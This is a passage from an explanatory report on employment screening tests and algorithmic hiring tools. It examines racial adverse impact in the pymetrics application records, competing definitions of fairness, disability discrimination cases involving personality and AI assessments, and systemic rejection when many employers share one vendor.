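For decades, researchers believed that ability tests were the most valid tests but also had the largest racial gap. This left employers who cared about both performance and diversity with few good options. They could weight several measures to maximise validity, but with the validity of ability tests estimated at 0.51, ability got the most weight and most of the gap remained. Weighting the measures equally reduced the gap but also lowered validity somewhat. They could also set a very low cutoff on the ability test, but that lost most of the benefit of using it.

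Adding a measure with a small gap helps less than one might expect. If two measures count equally, the gap in their combined score is

combined gap = (gap 1 + gap 2) / √(2 + 2r)

where r is the correlation between the two measures. Suppose an employer adds a structured interview (gap 0.23) to an ability test (gap 0.79) and the two correlate at 0.3. The combined gap is 1.02 / 1.61, or 0.63, although the average of the two gaps is 0.51. At a cutoff that half of the white applicants pass, the impact ratio rises from 0.43 to 0.53. If the employer used the interview alone, it would be 0.82.

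Under the earlier estimates, dropping the ability test appeared to reduce validity greatly. Under the revised estimates, dropping it from a set of six common methods reduces validity by only 0.05, and the weight it should receive when included falls from the highest of the six to the fourth highest. Sackett and colleagues also compared every possible combination of the six methods. Among combinations of the same size, those without the ability test had almost the same average validity as those with it.

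Berry and colleagues found that leaving out ability tests generally has little or no effect on validity and substantially reduces adverse impact, so ability tests are not what drives the trade-off between validity and diversity. An employer still has to give up some validity to reach an impact ratio of 0.8, though less than researchers used to think. One reason is that the structured interview's ratio falls when fewer applicants pass, from 0.82 if half of the white applicants pass to about 0.65 if 10% do.

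De Corte, Lievens and Sackett found in *Validity and Adverse Impact Potential of Predictor Composite Formation* (2008) that ad hoc weightings of selection measures usually aren't Pareto-optimal, meaning that a different weighting would improve validity or diversity without reducing the other. An employer that has never calculated the optimal weightings may be able to reduce adverse impact without losing validity.

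The new estimates matter most to employers that combine several methods before rejecting anyone, and help less when an ability test rejects applicants at the first screen. Sackett and colleagues still see a place for ability tests, especially in jobs with long and expensive training, where ability remains the best available predictor. But they say some employers might reasonably decide that including an ability test harms diversity more than it improves the prediction of performance.

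### What the pymetrics records show

The figures so far combine averages from research samples with idealised bell curves. Bommasani and colleagues counted actual outcomes in the pymetrics records of about 4.2 million applications. About 40% of applicants had stated their race.

When the researchers pooled all the applications, no racial group fell below the four-fifths line. The models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The rate for Black people's applications was 0.90 of the rate for white people's (0.525 / 0.583), the lowest ratio of any group.

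The researchers then tested each position separately, because the US guidelines apply to selection for a particular job. They counted adverse impact only if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was also too large to be a likely accident. To check the second condition, they calculated

z = difference in pass rates / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where p is the pass rate of the two groups together and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each. A z of at least 1.96 counts as statistically significant. Say that 60% of 200 white applicants and 45% of 40 Black applicants pass. The impact ratio is 0.75, but z is only 1.75, so the position does not count. If there were 80 Black applicants with the same pass rate, z would be 2.28 and it would.

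Bommasani and colleagues ran hundreds of these tests, so some positions would have been flagged by chance. To limit this, they applied a correction that keeps the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%. They included a position only if at least 30 applicants had stated their race. The percentages in the third column are shares of the positions tested for that group, not of all 1,746 positions in the records.

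| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

The 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants attracted more than a quarter of all applications from Black people, 39,986 in total, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. Without the correction for multiple tests, the number of positions with adverse impact rises from 82 to 136, or 17.6% of positions. Bommasani and colleagues think the uncorrected figure may matter just as much in practice, since a regulator can choose which employers to investigate.

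They also calculated that the models would have recommended 11,513 more applications from Black people and 29,320 more from Asian people if each of these positions had passed the affected group at the same rate as the most successful group. Averaged over the 39,986 applications from Black people, the difference in pass rates is about 29 percentage points, so these positions did not miss the 0.8 line narrowly. For Asian applicants the average difference was about 25 points.

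Positions in computing and mathematics were among the worst for Black applicants. Of the 48 tested, 16.7% showed adverse impact, compared with 3.1% of the 64 in sales. About half the positions had no occupation code, so the comparison between kinds of work is incomplete.

### Why pooling hides the differences

Overall pass rates can hide differences between groups within individual positions. In an extreme example from Bommasani and colleagues, a vendor's models recommend only men for jobs as doctors and only women for jobs as nurses, yet the overall pass rates for men and women could be equal. In the pymetrics records, a minority of positions have large differences, and combining them with the other positions makes the overall difference smaller.

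Pooling can also reverse a difference when groups apply for different jobs. In this invented example, 100 white and 100 Black people apply to two positions, and the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.75 for both positions.

| | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 16 of 20 (80%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Analyst job | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
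| Both jobs together | 48 of 100 (48%) | 54 of 100 (54%) |

Black applicants pass at a lower rate for each job but at a higher rate overall, because most of them applied for the job that is easier to get. A vendor that published only the bottom row could truthfully report no adverse impact against them.

Gender differences were much smaller. The models recommended 55.1% of applications from women and 55.7% from men, and there was adverse impact against women in 17 positions and against men in one. When the researchers divided applicants by both race and gender, 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against them, as did 35.4% of Black men's. These shares are higher partly because the most successful of eight groups will usually have a higher pass rate than the most successful of four, which lowers the other groups' ratios to it.

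### The missing 60%

The records do not give a race for about 60% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues did not guess it, and had no names to guess from. They expect their results to understate the number of people affected, because they could not count those who had not stated their race, and because many smaller positions had fewer than the minimum of 30 applicants.

That is convincing for the number of people affected, but it is less clear that the 10.62% itself is too low. Employers decide whether pymetrics may ask for demographic data, and most people answer when asked, so much of the missing data probably comes from employers that did not allow the question. If those employers are less concerned about fairness than the rest, adverse impact may be more common among their positions, but nobody can check that from these records. The people who declined to answer might also differ from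 those who answered.

The categories and the 0.8 threshold are American, but many applicants were from other countries. Only 16% gave the United States as their country, over half gave none, and the most common city was London. The difference in pass rates at a position exists wherever the applicants live, but the ratio's legal meaning depends on the country.

Ordinary hiring gives some sense of scale. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to large US companies and, according to Bommasani and colleagues, found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of positions. The invented applicants were designed to be equally qualified, so a difference in how employers responded shows that they reacted to the name. The pymetrics models don't use names, and their applicants really do differ in how they play the games, so comparing the two percentages does not show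 whether the software is more or less biased than the employers.

### Debiasing, and the audit that pymetrics paid for

pymetrics did try to prevent adverse impact. As *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* describes it, each game produces between one and ten measurements, and the company checks each of them for differences between groups. Its patent reports tests by gender, by eight racial categories and by four age bands.

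Checking each measurement separately can miss a large gap in the total score, because small gaps add up. If a score is the sum of 16 unrelated measurements, each with a gap of 0.1 standard deviations in the same direction, the gap in the total is 1.6 / √16, or 0.4 standard deviations. At a cutoff that half of the higher-scoring group pass, the impact ratio would be 0.92 for each measurement alone and 0.69 for the total.

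pymetrics therefore also tests whole models, a process that Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues examined in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). The company keeps a "bias group" for each model, usually more than 10,000 past players who stated their race and gender, with equal numbers from each group. It searches for a combination of features that recognises the client's staff well and has little adverse impact in the bias group. The finished model must have an impact ratio of at least 0.8 at two cutoffs, one that passes the top half of scores and one that passes the top 30%. If no model qualifies, the company does not deploy one.

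An invented model with two features, reaction speed and planning, illustrates how the search works. Two groups differ by 0.6 on reaction speed and do not differ on planning. The features are unrelated to each other, and each correlates 0.2 with performance.

| Weight on speed : weight on planning | Gap in the score | Impact ratio if 50% of the higher-scoring group pass | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
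| 1 : 1 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| 1 : 3 | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 0 : 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Reducing the weight on speed raises the ratio above 0.8 and lowers validity by only 0.03. Removing speed altogether lowers validity much more. Employers face the same trade-off when they weight whole tests, but the software can try thousands of combinations.

Wilson and colleagues, four of whom worked at Northeastern University and four at pymetrics, published the audit, though the pymetrics staff did not write the methods or results. pymetrics paid for it through a grant that the university received before the auditors delivered their findings. In the summer of 2020 the auditors read the source code, examined files from seven client projects and tried to trick the system by feeding it manipulated data about a client's staff. They could not produce a biased model without the code flagging it. Race and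 gender were not inputs to the models. The software did not stop data scientists from deploying unchecked models, but the company required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.

They also found that some groups had more missing game data than others, and that the company filled the gaps with the median for all players. When they filled the gaps in other ways, the model still passed the four-fifths test at cutoffs up to the 80th percentile. This doesn't show that the model would pass for an employer that takes only the top tenth.

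The auditors concluded that pymetrics passed, within the agreed limits of the audit. They did not examine how models performed on real applicants after deployment, test combinations of race and gender, or ask whether the games measure anything relevant to the job. They also could not make claims about models that pymetrics had customised for particular clients.

The audit is consistent with what Bommasani and colleagues found later. A model can have little adverse impact among thousands of past players and a lot among the people who apply for one engineering job, since the applicants may differ from the players in age, education or experience. Wilson and colleagues foresaw this problem and considered the company's promise to retest models on real applicants a reasonable safeguard, but the audit did not cover that retesting. pymetrics may have withdrawn some of the 82 models after a retest,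 but by then applicants had already received their results.

pymetrics's own researchers had published a more favourable analysis. It covered 60 models that screened about 400,000 candidates for 26 employers in 2019 and 2020, and reported average impact ratios of 0.93 for Black candidates compared with white ones, 0.97 for Hispanic candidates compared with white ones, and 0.98 for women compared with men. They argued that this was a great improvement on cognitive ability tests, and it is. Even the average of 0.84 that Bommasani and colleagues calculated for Black applicants across positions is about twice the ratio that an ability test would give at a similar cutoff.

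Bommasani and colleagues object that the company's analysis reported only aggregate results. The company's own figures are also consistent with the later finding. The ratios for Black candidates had an average of 0.93 and a standard deviation of 0.10, so if they followed a bell curve, about one model in ten would have been below 0.8. pymetrics's researchers also compared Black candidates with white ones, while Bommasani and colleagues compared each group with whichever group did best at that position, which gives lower ratios.

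Unlike most vendors, pymetrics released its testing software publicly and gave outsiders its data. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* reports that the industry rarely discloses how it tries to make assessments unbiased. Other vendors' assessments could have more or less adverse impact than pymetrics'.

### Equal pass rates or equal predictions

The four-fifths rule equates fairness with roughly equal pass rates. Psychologists who study hiring have often preferred a different standard, under which a test is fair if the same score predicts the same performance in every group. A test can meet this standard and still have severe adverse impact.

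Suppose that group A averages 0.8 standard deviations higher than group B on an ability test, and that the test has a validity of 0.31 in both groups. The test then predicts that group B will perform 0.31 × 0.8, or 0.25, standard deviations lower on the job. If that is the real difference, the test's predictions are equally accurate for both groups. Also suppose that the employer sets a cutoff that half of group A passes, and that "performs well" means performing better than the average member of group A.

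| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would perform well | 50% | 40% |
| Pass the test | 50% | 21% |
| Of those who pass, would perform well | 60% | 57% |
| Of those who would perform well, pass | 60% | 30% |

People who pass the test are about equally likely to do well whichever group they come from, so the test looks fair to the employer. But an applicant from group B who would be good at the job is half as likely to pass as an equally good applicant from group A, because the gap in scores is more than three times the gap in performance. The mismatch between these gaps is greater when a test's validity is lower, so the reduction in the validity estimate from 0.51 to 0.31 weakens the case for accepting adverse impact in exchange for accuracy.

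If the employer instead let the top half of each group through, a good worker from either group would have about a 60% chance of passing. But only about 50% of the people who passed from group B would perform well, compared with 60% from group A. No cutoff makes every row of the table equal, so an employer has to decide which kind of error matters more. Wilson and colleagues note that researchers have proved that some definitions of fairness are mathematically incompatible.

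Judging a test by whether it predicts equally well for each group also requires an unbiased measure of job performance. If supervisors underrate Black workers, a test that underrates Black applicants to the same degree will seem to predict their performance accurately. Judging a test by whether groups pass at equal rates avoids this problem because it doesn't use ratings.

But equal pass rates have a weakness of their own, which is that a bad test can achieve them easily. Random error in a score shrinks the gap between groups:

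observed gap = true gap × √reliability

If the true gap on some ability is 0.8 standard deviations and a game measures that ability with a reliability of 0.25, the observed gap is 0.4. At a cutoff that half of the higher-scoring group pass, the impact ratio rises from 0.42 to 0.69 only because the game measures the ability badly. A vendor's test may therefore have low adverse impact because it is well designed or because it is noisy, and employers can't tell which from the ratio alone.

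The published evidence does not show whether pymetrics's games predict job performance. Wilson and colleagues, who are computer scientists, considered the games' validity outside their expertise. The company showed them validation results in a confidential presentation, and they urged it to publish them. In its own study, the company tested whether each model could recognise client employees whose data it had held back from training. This does not show whether recommended applicants go on to do good work. A screen that picked names at random would have an impact ratio close to 1 for every position with many applicants, and it could still reject 42% of applications, as the models did.

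## Disabled and neurodivergent applicants

An employer that asks applicants their race can count how many from each group pass a test, but it seldom knows which applicants are disabled. A test can also disadvantage disabled applicants more directly, by measuring the disability itself. This can happen to people with physical, sensory or mental health conditions, and to neurodivergent people, whose minds work differently from most people's, for example because they have autism, dyslexia or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

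### How a test can measure a disability

Applicants lose points on many personality questionnaires for admitting to worry or mood changes, which are also symptoms of common mental illnesses. The Wall Street Journal's *Are workplace personality tests fair?* collected examples from large US employers. The electronics chain RadioShack asked applicants whether they "can experience many mood changes" in a day, and the supermarket chain Kroger asked whether they were always cheerful. McDonald's asked how long they took to feel happy again after something very bad happened, and said it used such questions to encourage candid answers, not to judge qualifications.

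Suppose a questionnaire has seven statements about work and three about mood, each worth 1 to 4 points, and a pass mark of 28. An applicant who scores 3 on every statement gets 30 and passes. Another also scores 3 on each work statement but, because of an illness that treatment keeps under control, scores only 1 on each mood statement and fails with 24.

Time limits can have a similar effect. Criteria Corp's aptitude test allows 15 minutes for 50 questions, or 18 seconds each. Suppose one applicant needs 18 seconds per question, including 8 to read it. A dyslexic applicant who reasons just as well but takes 16 seconds to read needs 26 seconds per question, and so reaches only 34 of the 50. If both get 80% of their answers right, the first scores 40 and the second about 27. Reading speed matters for answering customers in a live chat, but much less for repairing machines.

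Other tests ask applicants to name the emotion on a face, which many autistic people find hard. That skill may matter for a care worker who has to notice a patient's distress, but lacking it is a poor reason to reject a programmer.

Games that record reaction times penalise people whose hands shake or move slowly. In the invented warehouse example, the model had learned to favour quick play, so an applicant with a tremor would score 0.29 and fail, even if the tremor had no effect on the work.

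If interview software mistranscribes the speech of a deaf applicant or someone with a stammer, the model scores answers the person never gave. In the interview study by Hickman and colleagues, the conscientiousness models gave higher scores to people who said more and used longer words, so a transcript with missing words would probably lower the score. HireVue's decision to stop analysing faces helps applicants with unusual expressions or little eye contact, but not those whose speech is mistranscribed.

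### Why audits rarely detect these errors

A test can make these errors and still have a good validity coefficient. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, 20 have a condition that lowers their scores by one standard deviation without affecting their work. If half of the other applicants pass, only about three of the 20 will, compared with 10 if they didn't have the condition. Because the 20 are such a small part of the pool, a validity coefficient of 0.300 falls only to 0.297, a difference that no ordinary validation study could detect.

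Comparing pass rates, as auditors do for race, works better, but only if the employer knows which applicants have the condition. The table uses the same z calculation as the race audits, where a z of 1.96 or more counts as statistically significant.

| What the employer knows | Pass rate of the known group | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 people with the condition | 3 of 20 | 0.30 | 3.1 |
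| Only the five who disclosed it | 1 of 5 | 0.40 | 1.3 |
| 20 people with various disabilities, of whom the test affects five | 9 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.4 |

A timed test may harm dyslexic applicants but not deaf applicants, while transcript errors may do the reverse. An audit with a single "disabled" category can hide such harm. In the last row, the combined group passes the four-fifths test even though four of the five people affected fail.

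Employers in the United States generally may not ask about a disability before making a job offer. The rule protects applicants, but it also keeps auditors from learning who is disabled. California now requires employers to keep records on automated hiring tools, but the applicant data listed in DCI Consulting's *CA FEHA Amendments Cheat Sheet* (2026) are race, sex and national origin, not disability.

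Test sellers told The Wall Street Journal that their own studies found no adverse impact by race or gender, but the newspaper reported that little work had been done on disability. According to Law360, Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said that civil rights advocates have long been particularly concerned about disability discrimination by AI screening programs.

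Researchers could avoid the legal difficulty by testing volunteers whose diagnosis they know, outside any job application. This formula gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap in average scores:

people in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / gap²

Detecting a gap of 0.4 standard deviations takes about 98 people with the condition and 98 without it, and each condition needs its own sample. A large vendor could easily collect samples of this size. pymetrics kept data from more than 10,000 past players to check its models for differences by race and gender.

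### The rule against medical tests before a job offer

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) bars employers from giving applicants a medical examination before a job offer. Employers may give current employees medical tests only if the tests are job-related and necessary to the business, and they need a good business reason to use any test that tends to screen out disabled people. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit considered whether a personality test can count as a medical examination.

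Rent-A-Center, a chain that rents out furniture and appliances, made employees who wanted promotion take nine tests. The tests included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which clinicians use to help diagnose psychiatric disorders. Employees had to mark statements such as "I commonly hear voices without knowing where they are coming from" as true or false. The company scored all the tests together and refused to consider anyone with more than 12 "weighted deviations" for promotion. Steven, Michael and Christopher Karraker, three brothers who had each exceeded the limit, sued on behalf of employees at 106 stores in Illinois.

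The brothers already worked for the company, but both sides agreed that the tests counted as pre-employment because they were required for a new position. The judges therefore used guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. The guidance lists seven factors for deciding whether a test is medical, including whether a health professional interprets it and whether it is designed to reveal an impairment. One factor can be enough. Under the guidance, a psychological test designed to identify a mental disorder is medical, but a test of honesty, preferences or habits is not.

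Rent-A-Center argued that it used the MMPI only to measure personality. Its lawyers suggested that someone might score high for depression after losing their keys that morning. The judges asked why an employer would refuse to promote someone for that. They reasoned that either the test was a very poor way to choose managers or it measured more than a passing mood.

A psychologist testifying for the company also said it had used a vocational scoring method instead of the clinical one. The court decided this made no difference, because a person with paranoid personality disorder would probably score high on the paranoia scale and lose the promotion under either method. It ruled that the MMPI was a medical examination and that the company had broken the law. Since Rent-A-Center had not argued that the test was necessary for the job, the court did not have to decide how well the test predicted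 performance.

The brothers gained little personally. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center Inc*, the trial court ordered the company to remove the results from its premises and ignore them in decisions about its Illinois staff. One brother received $5,000, and the company had to pay $155,328.85 in legal fees and costs. Steven Karraker's claim that he had missed a promotion failed, partly because he filed it too late.

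The ruling binds only federal courts in the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. *The ADA and Personality Testing* (2008), a post by the law journal MTTLR, describes a split with the Eighth Circuit over the MMPI and argues that the Seventh Circuit was right.

An ordinary Big Five questionnaire is probably not a medical examination under the wording of the EEOC's guidance, although it measures neuroticism, which overlaps with anxiety and depression. An applicant who objects to one would have to rely on the ban on tests that screen out disabled people, and would usually have to show that the test does so. Employers and vendors rarely collect the evidence needed.

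### Questionnaires for shop jobs

In 2007 Vicky Sandy, who has hearing and speech impairments, applied to be a cashier at a Kroger supermarket in West Virginia. Her application included a 50-question test meant to predict whether she would be friendly and communicate well with customers, according to *Woman Sues Over Personality Test Job Rejection* (Ellin, 2012). Gutman, a professor at the Florida Institute of Technology, reports that someone read the test aloud to her and that Kroger then rejected her. Her complaint led to a long EEOC investigation. The agency had to go to court to get validity studies from Kronos, the test's supplier, and a judge made the two sides split the estimated $75,000 cost of handing over the information.

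The drugstore chain CVS faced a similar complaint in Rhode Island, where state law forbids employers to seek information about applicants' mental health. Its questionnaire asked applicants whether they agreed with statements such as "Many people cannot be trusted." In 2011 state regulators made a preliminary finding of "probable cause" to believe that CVS might have broken the law. CVS removed the questions and settled with the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union without admitting or denying wrongdoing.

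The best-known case is that of Kyle Behm, an engineering student diagnosed with bipolar disorder. In 2012, about 18 months after the diagnosis, he applied for hourly jobs at Finish Line, Home Depot, Kroger, Lowe's, PetSmart, Walgreen and Yum Brands. All seven turned him down, although he had done similar work before and knew someone at his local Kroger. He told The Wall Street Journal that a Kroger employee said he had scored "red", meaning he might ignore customers when he was upset.

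Behm's father, a retired corporate lawyer, wrote to all seven companies. He said most denied wrongdoing but suggested they could find his son a job if the family agreed not to take legal action. The family instead filed complaints with the EEOC, which added those against Kroger and PetSmart to its existing investigation, as the ABA Journal's *Do job personality tests discriminate?* also reports. The agency was still reviewing the other five when the newspaper wrote about the case.

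Kroger and Home Depot declined to comment. Walgreen would not discuss the accusations but pointed to its recruitment programmes for disabled people. PetSmart said it was committed to fair recruitment, Finish Line stood by its policies, and Lowe's said its test complied with the ADA. The newspaper could not reach Yum.

Kroger later changed its test without explaining why. The 2012 version had about 80 personality questions, and a later one had only 12, along with hypothetical work situations and questions beginning "When at work I…". The changes probably made the test less like a clinical questionnaire. Research on personality tests suggests that questions about work also predict performance better.

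Behm's experience does not prove that companies rejected him because his illness affected his questionnaire results. He learned his result at only one company, and companies turn down hourly applicants for many reasons. But the reported explanation for his "red" score was a guess about his mood, and he said that his condition had never been a problem in earlier jobs.

Unicru created the tests that Kroger and PetSmart used, and it also supplied the retail chain in Autor and Scarborough's study. An employer cannot tell from the longer average stays in that study whether the test has wrongly rejected someone like Behm.

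### Complaints about newer assessments

The next group of complaints concerned three tools from the consulting firm Aon: ADEPT-15, a personality questionnaire; gridChallenge, a game-like cognitive test that measures working memory; and vidAssess-AI, which scores recorded interviews on traits from ADEPT-15. The ACLU's *Model Cards for gridChallenge ADEPT 15 and vidAssess* (2024) describes how employers can combine scores and use them to rank candidates. Some of its details come from a technical manual that Aon had once made public but that the ACLU could no longer find.

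The ACLU's *In re Aon Consulting FTC Act complaint* (2024) asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Aon for marketing its hiring tools as "bias-free". According to Legal Dive, the complaint argues that ADEPT-15 measures characteristics that closely track autism and mental health conditions. The ACLU had already filed charges with the EEOC against Aon and an employer on behalf of a biracial, autistic applicant.

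In December 2025, Dustin Jones, who has autism, post-traumatic stress disorder and depression, sued Aon and MarketStar, which provides sales staff to other businesses. His *2025 Complaint against AON and MarketStar* (2025) alleges that MarketStar automatically rejects or downgrades low scorers, often before anyone reads their résumés. It also alleges discrimination against Black applicants. The EEOC had dismissed an earlier charge from Jones and given him notice of his right to sue.

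Jones took ADEPT-15 and gridChallenge on 13 February 2023 and then had interviews with a recruiter, a sales director and sales engineers. He says the interviews went well but he heard nothing after 27 February. Because the tests did not stop him at the first screen, his lawyers will need to show that the scores affected the later decision. Their argument about disability is also indirect, since they say that people with depression, anxiety and autism tend to score lower on emotional stability, and that Aon has never studied how such applicants do on its tests. If Aon has not studied this, it can't show that the tests are fair to these applicants, but Jones has no figures to show that they are unfair.

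In March 2025, the ACLU and other groups filed a complaint about the use of a HireVue video interview at the software company Intuit. The complainant, D.K., is a Deaf Pawnee woman who communicates in American Sign Language and in English with a deaf accent (ACLU, *HireVue Intuit Complaint of Discrimination*, 2025). She already worked for Intuit in customer service and wanted a promotion.

She asked for human-written captions so that she could follow the instructions and questions, according to HR Dive. Proskauer's *Another legal challenge to an AI interviewing tool*, a law firm's summary, reports allegations that Intuit refused, that parts of the interview had no subtitles, and that automated feedback advised her to "practice active listening". The complaint also alleges that the software could not accurately transcribe her speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *Intuit, HireVue Accused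 of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025).

Missing captions and speech recognition errors are separate failures. Missing captions would have made it harder for D.K. to understand the questions, whoever judged her answers. Speech recognition errors would matter only if the decision depended on a transcript or a score based on one. The feedback is awkward for both companies, but it does not prove that she was denied the promotion because of a score. Public Justice (2025), one of the groups that filed the complaint, presents the technology as working worse for deaf and non-white applicants in general, but one person's interview can't establish that.

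On 6 October 2026 the ACLU and its Northern California branch asked the California Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corp, the maker of the 15-minute aptitude test. The complaint is mainly about Emotify, a test of "emotional intelligence" in which applicants match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions. The ACLU (2026) argues that Emotify closely resembles clinical tests for autism, and that using it before a job offer is therefore probably an illegal medical inquiry under the ADA and California law.

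Karraker only partly supports the ACLU's argument that Emotify is a medical test. The MMPI was a clinical test, whereas Criteria sells Emotify as a measure of a skill, and under the EEOC's guidance it matters what a test is designed to reveal. The guidance does not specify how closely a test must resemble a clinical one to count as medical. The ACLU also argues that Emotify unfairly screens out autistic people. That argument does not require the test to be medical, but the ACLU would have to show that autistic applicants get lower scores, and the announcement includes no figures to support its claim that unfair exclusion is likely. Criteria's customers would also have a stronger defence for jobs in which reading faces matters.

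None of the complaints about Aon, HireVue and Emotify has yet produced a ruling on whether the test discriminates.

### Accommodations

An accommodation is a change to the hiring process that gives a disabled applicant a fair chance to show they can do the job. It might be captions, extra time, a person instead of software, or a different test. Under California's rules, employers may have to provide one when an automated tool measures things such as reaction time, tone of voice or facial expression.

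The right accommodation depends on what caused the error. In the timed test example, 25% more time would let the dyslexic applicant reach 43 questions instead of 34, raising the score from about 27 to about 34. That closes only about half of the gap with the other applicant, who scored 40. Extra time would not help an applicant who lost points for admitting to changes of mood. The employer would need to ignore those answers or assess the applicant in some other way.

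Applicants have good reasons not to ask for accommodations. A request usually reveals a disability to an employer that could not legally have asked about it, at a stage when rejection is easiest. Applicants often don't know what a test measures, because vendors treat their scoring methods as trade secrets, so they can't tell whether they need an accommodation. Behm did not tell Kroger about his diagnosis and had no duty to. The questionnaire looked like an ordinary form. Jones took his tests on the day the invitation arrived. D.K. did ask, and if her account is correct, Intuit refused.

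Home Depot, one of the companies that turned Behm down, has since tried to make it easier for applicants to ask for accommodations. According to The Arc, which campaigns for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, the company now explains each step of its hiring process in plain language and gives examples of the help applicants can request. They can bring in a job coach or ask to skip the online assessment. A named option is easier to ask for than an unspecified "reasonable accommodation", and the applicant may not have to work out which part of the test is the problem.

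Skipping the test helps only if the alternative is fairer. Colin Killick, who runs the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, says in the ACLU's announcement that employers routinely turn down well-qualified autistic people for avoiding eye contact or small talk. Human interviewers make those judgements, so a game or written exercise without conversation could remove that barrier for some autistic applicants, provided that it doesn't test reading faces or reacting quickly instead. Structured interviews leave less room for small talk, and employers could send the questions in advance at almost no cost.

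## Being rejected by many employers through one vendor

If one employer's test wrongly rejects an applicant, they can apply elsewhere, but that helps less if the next employer uses the same vendor. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many employers rely on the same or similar algorithms, and "systemic rejection" when an applicant fails the screen for every position they apply for. The pymetrics records are unusually good evidence on both because they follow the same people across employers.

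Many large employers share a vendor. By May 2023 more than 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, used HireVue. One reason, according to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), is that few organisations have the resources to build their own system.

### How one rejection leads to the next

Pymetrics reuses game results for 330 days, so someone who played badly because the phone rang will have the same bad results with every pymetrics client during that time. On an assessment with a test-retest correlation of 0.72, such as HireVue's, 12 of the 60 people who fail in the pool of 100 would pass if they took it again, but they can't retake it when a vendor reuses stored results.

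Some employers also share a model. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models used by more than one company, and 142 pairs of employers with at least one model in common. Someone who applied to both employers in a pair would get the same score from each, though they might reasonably think two companies had assessed them separately. This was rare because very few people applied to two employers with the same model.

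Different models can also reject the same people if they give similar weight to the same features. Suppose that two employers each reject half of their applicants, using scores built from reaction speed and planning. If the two features are unrelated and equally spread out, the correlation between the employers' scores is

correlation = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / √[(a₁² + a₂²)(b₁² + b₂²)]

where a₁ and a₂ are employer A's weights for speed and planning, and b₁ and b₂ are employer B's. Employer A uses 0.6 and 0.4. If scores follow a bell curve, this is how often employer B would reject someone whom employer A had rejected:

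| Employer B's weights (speed, planning) | Correlation with A's scores | Share of A's rejects whom B also rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.98 | 94% |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.74 | 77% |
| 0, 1 | 0.55 | 69% |
| B uses unrelated features | 0 | 50% |

### How many people got no recommendation

About 84% of the people in the pymetrics records applied for only one position, so systemic rejection could affect only the other half a million. Of the 35,712 people who applied for exactly four positions, 10%, or about 3,600, were not recommended for any of them. Of the 522 who applied for ten, 4%, or about 21, were not recommended for any.

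Some people would fail four screens in a row by bad luck. To estimate how many, Bommasani and colleagues compared each applicant with a set of strangers. If Ana applied to three firms and failed at all of them, the comparison asks how often three randomly chosen applicants, one at each firm, would all have failed. This is the baseline of independent decisions, and for one applicant it is a simple product:

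chance of no recommendation = (1 − pass rate 1) × (1 − pass rate 2) × …

On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If the decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied four times (0.418⁴) would receive no recommendation, as would about 0.02% of those who applied ten times, which is less than one person in 522. The actual shares were 10% for four applications and 4% for ten.

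This check is only rough, because some people apply mainly for jobs that are hard to get. If half of the applicants chose four positions that each reject 60%, and the other half chose four that each reject 23.6%, the average rejection rate would still be 41.8%, but 6.6% of people would be rejected for all four by chance. Bommasani and colleagues therefore calculated the baseline from the pass rates of the positions each person had applied for. Systemic rejection was still well above this baseline at every number of applications.

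An excess over the baseline doesn't prove that the models made mistakes, because the baseline treats applicants as interchangeable when they aren't. If some people are less suited to the jobs they apply for, careful recruiters working independently would also tend to reject the same ones. The records don't include a measure of applicants' quality, so they can't be used to separate deserved rejections from repeated errors.

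Bommasani and colleagues studied hiring without a single vendor using the 83,000 fictitious applications that Kline, Rose and Walters had sent to 108 large US firms. An application succeeded if it received a callback from the employer, as about a quarter did. Bommasani's team counted applications as coming from one person if they shared a name and other personal details, such as race, gender and club memberships.

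| Applications sent | Fictitious applicants | Expected to get no callback if decisions were independent | Got no callback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 375 | 1.6% | 1.9% |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the excess in the pymetrics data may be specific to relying on one vendor. But Kline, Rose and Walters had designed the applications to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to reject the same applicants. Real applicants differ, and employers would probably reject some of the same people even if each used its own method. The comparison shows that employers can decide independently, but not how much of the overlap in the pymetrics data comes from the software.

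Total rejection was not more common at pymetrics either. Among the fictitious applicants with four applications, 28.9% heard from nobody, compared with 10% of pymetrics applicants who got no recommendation, because a callback is much harder to get than a recommendation.

### What if they had applied for more jobs?

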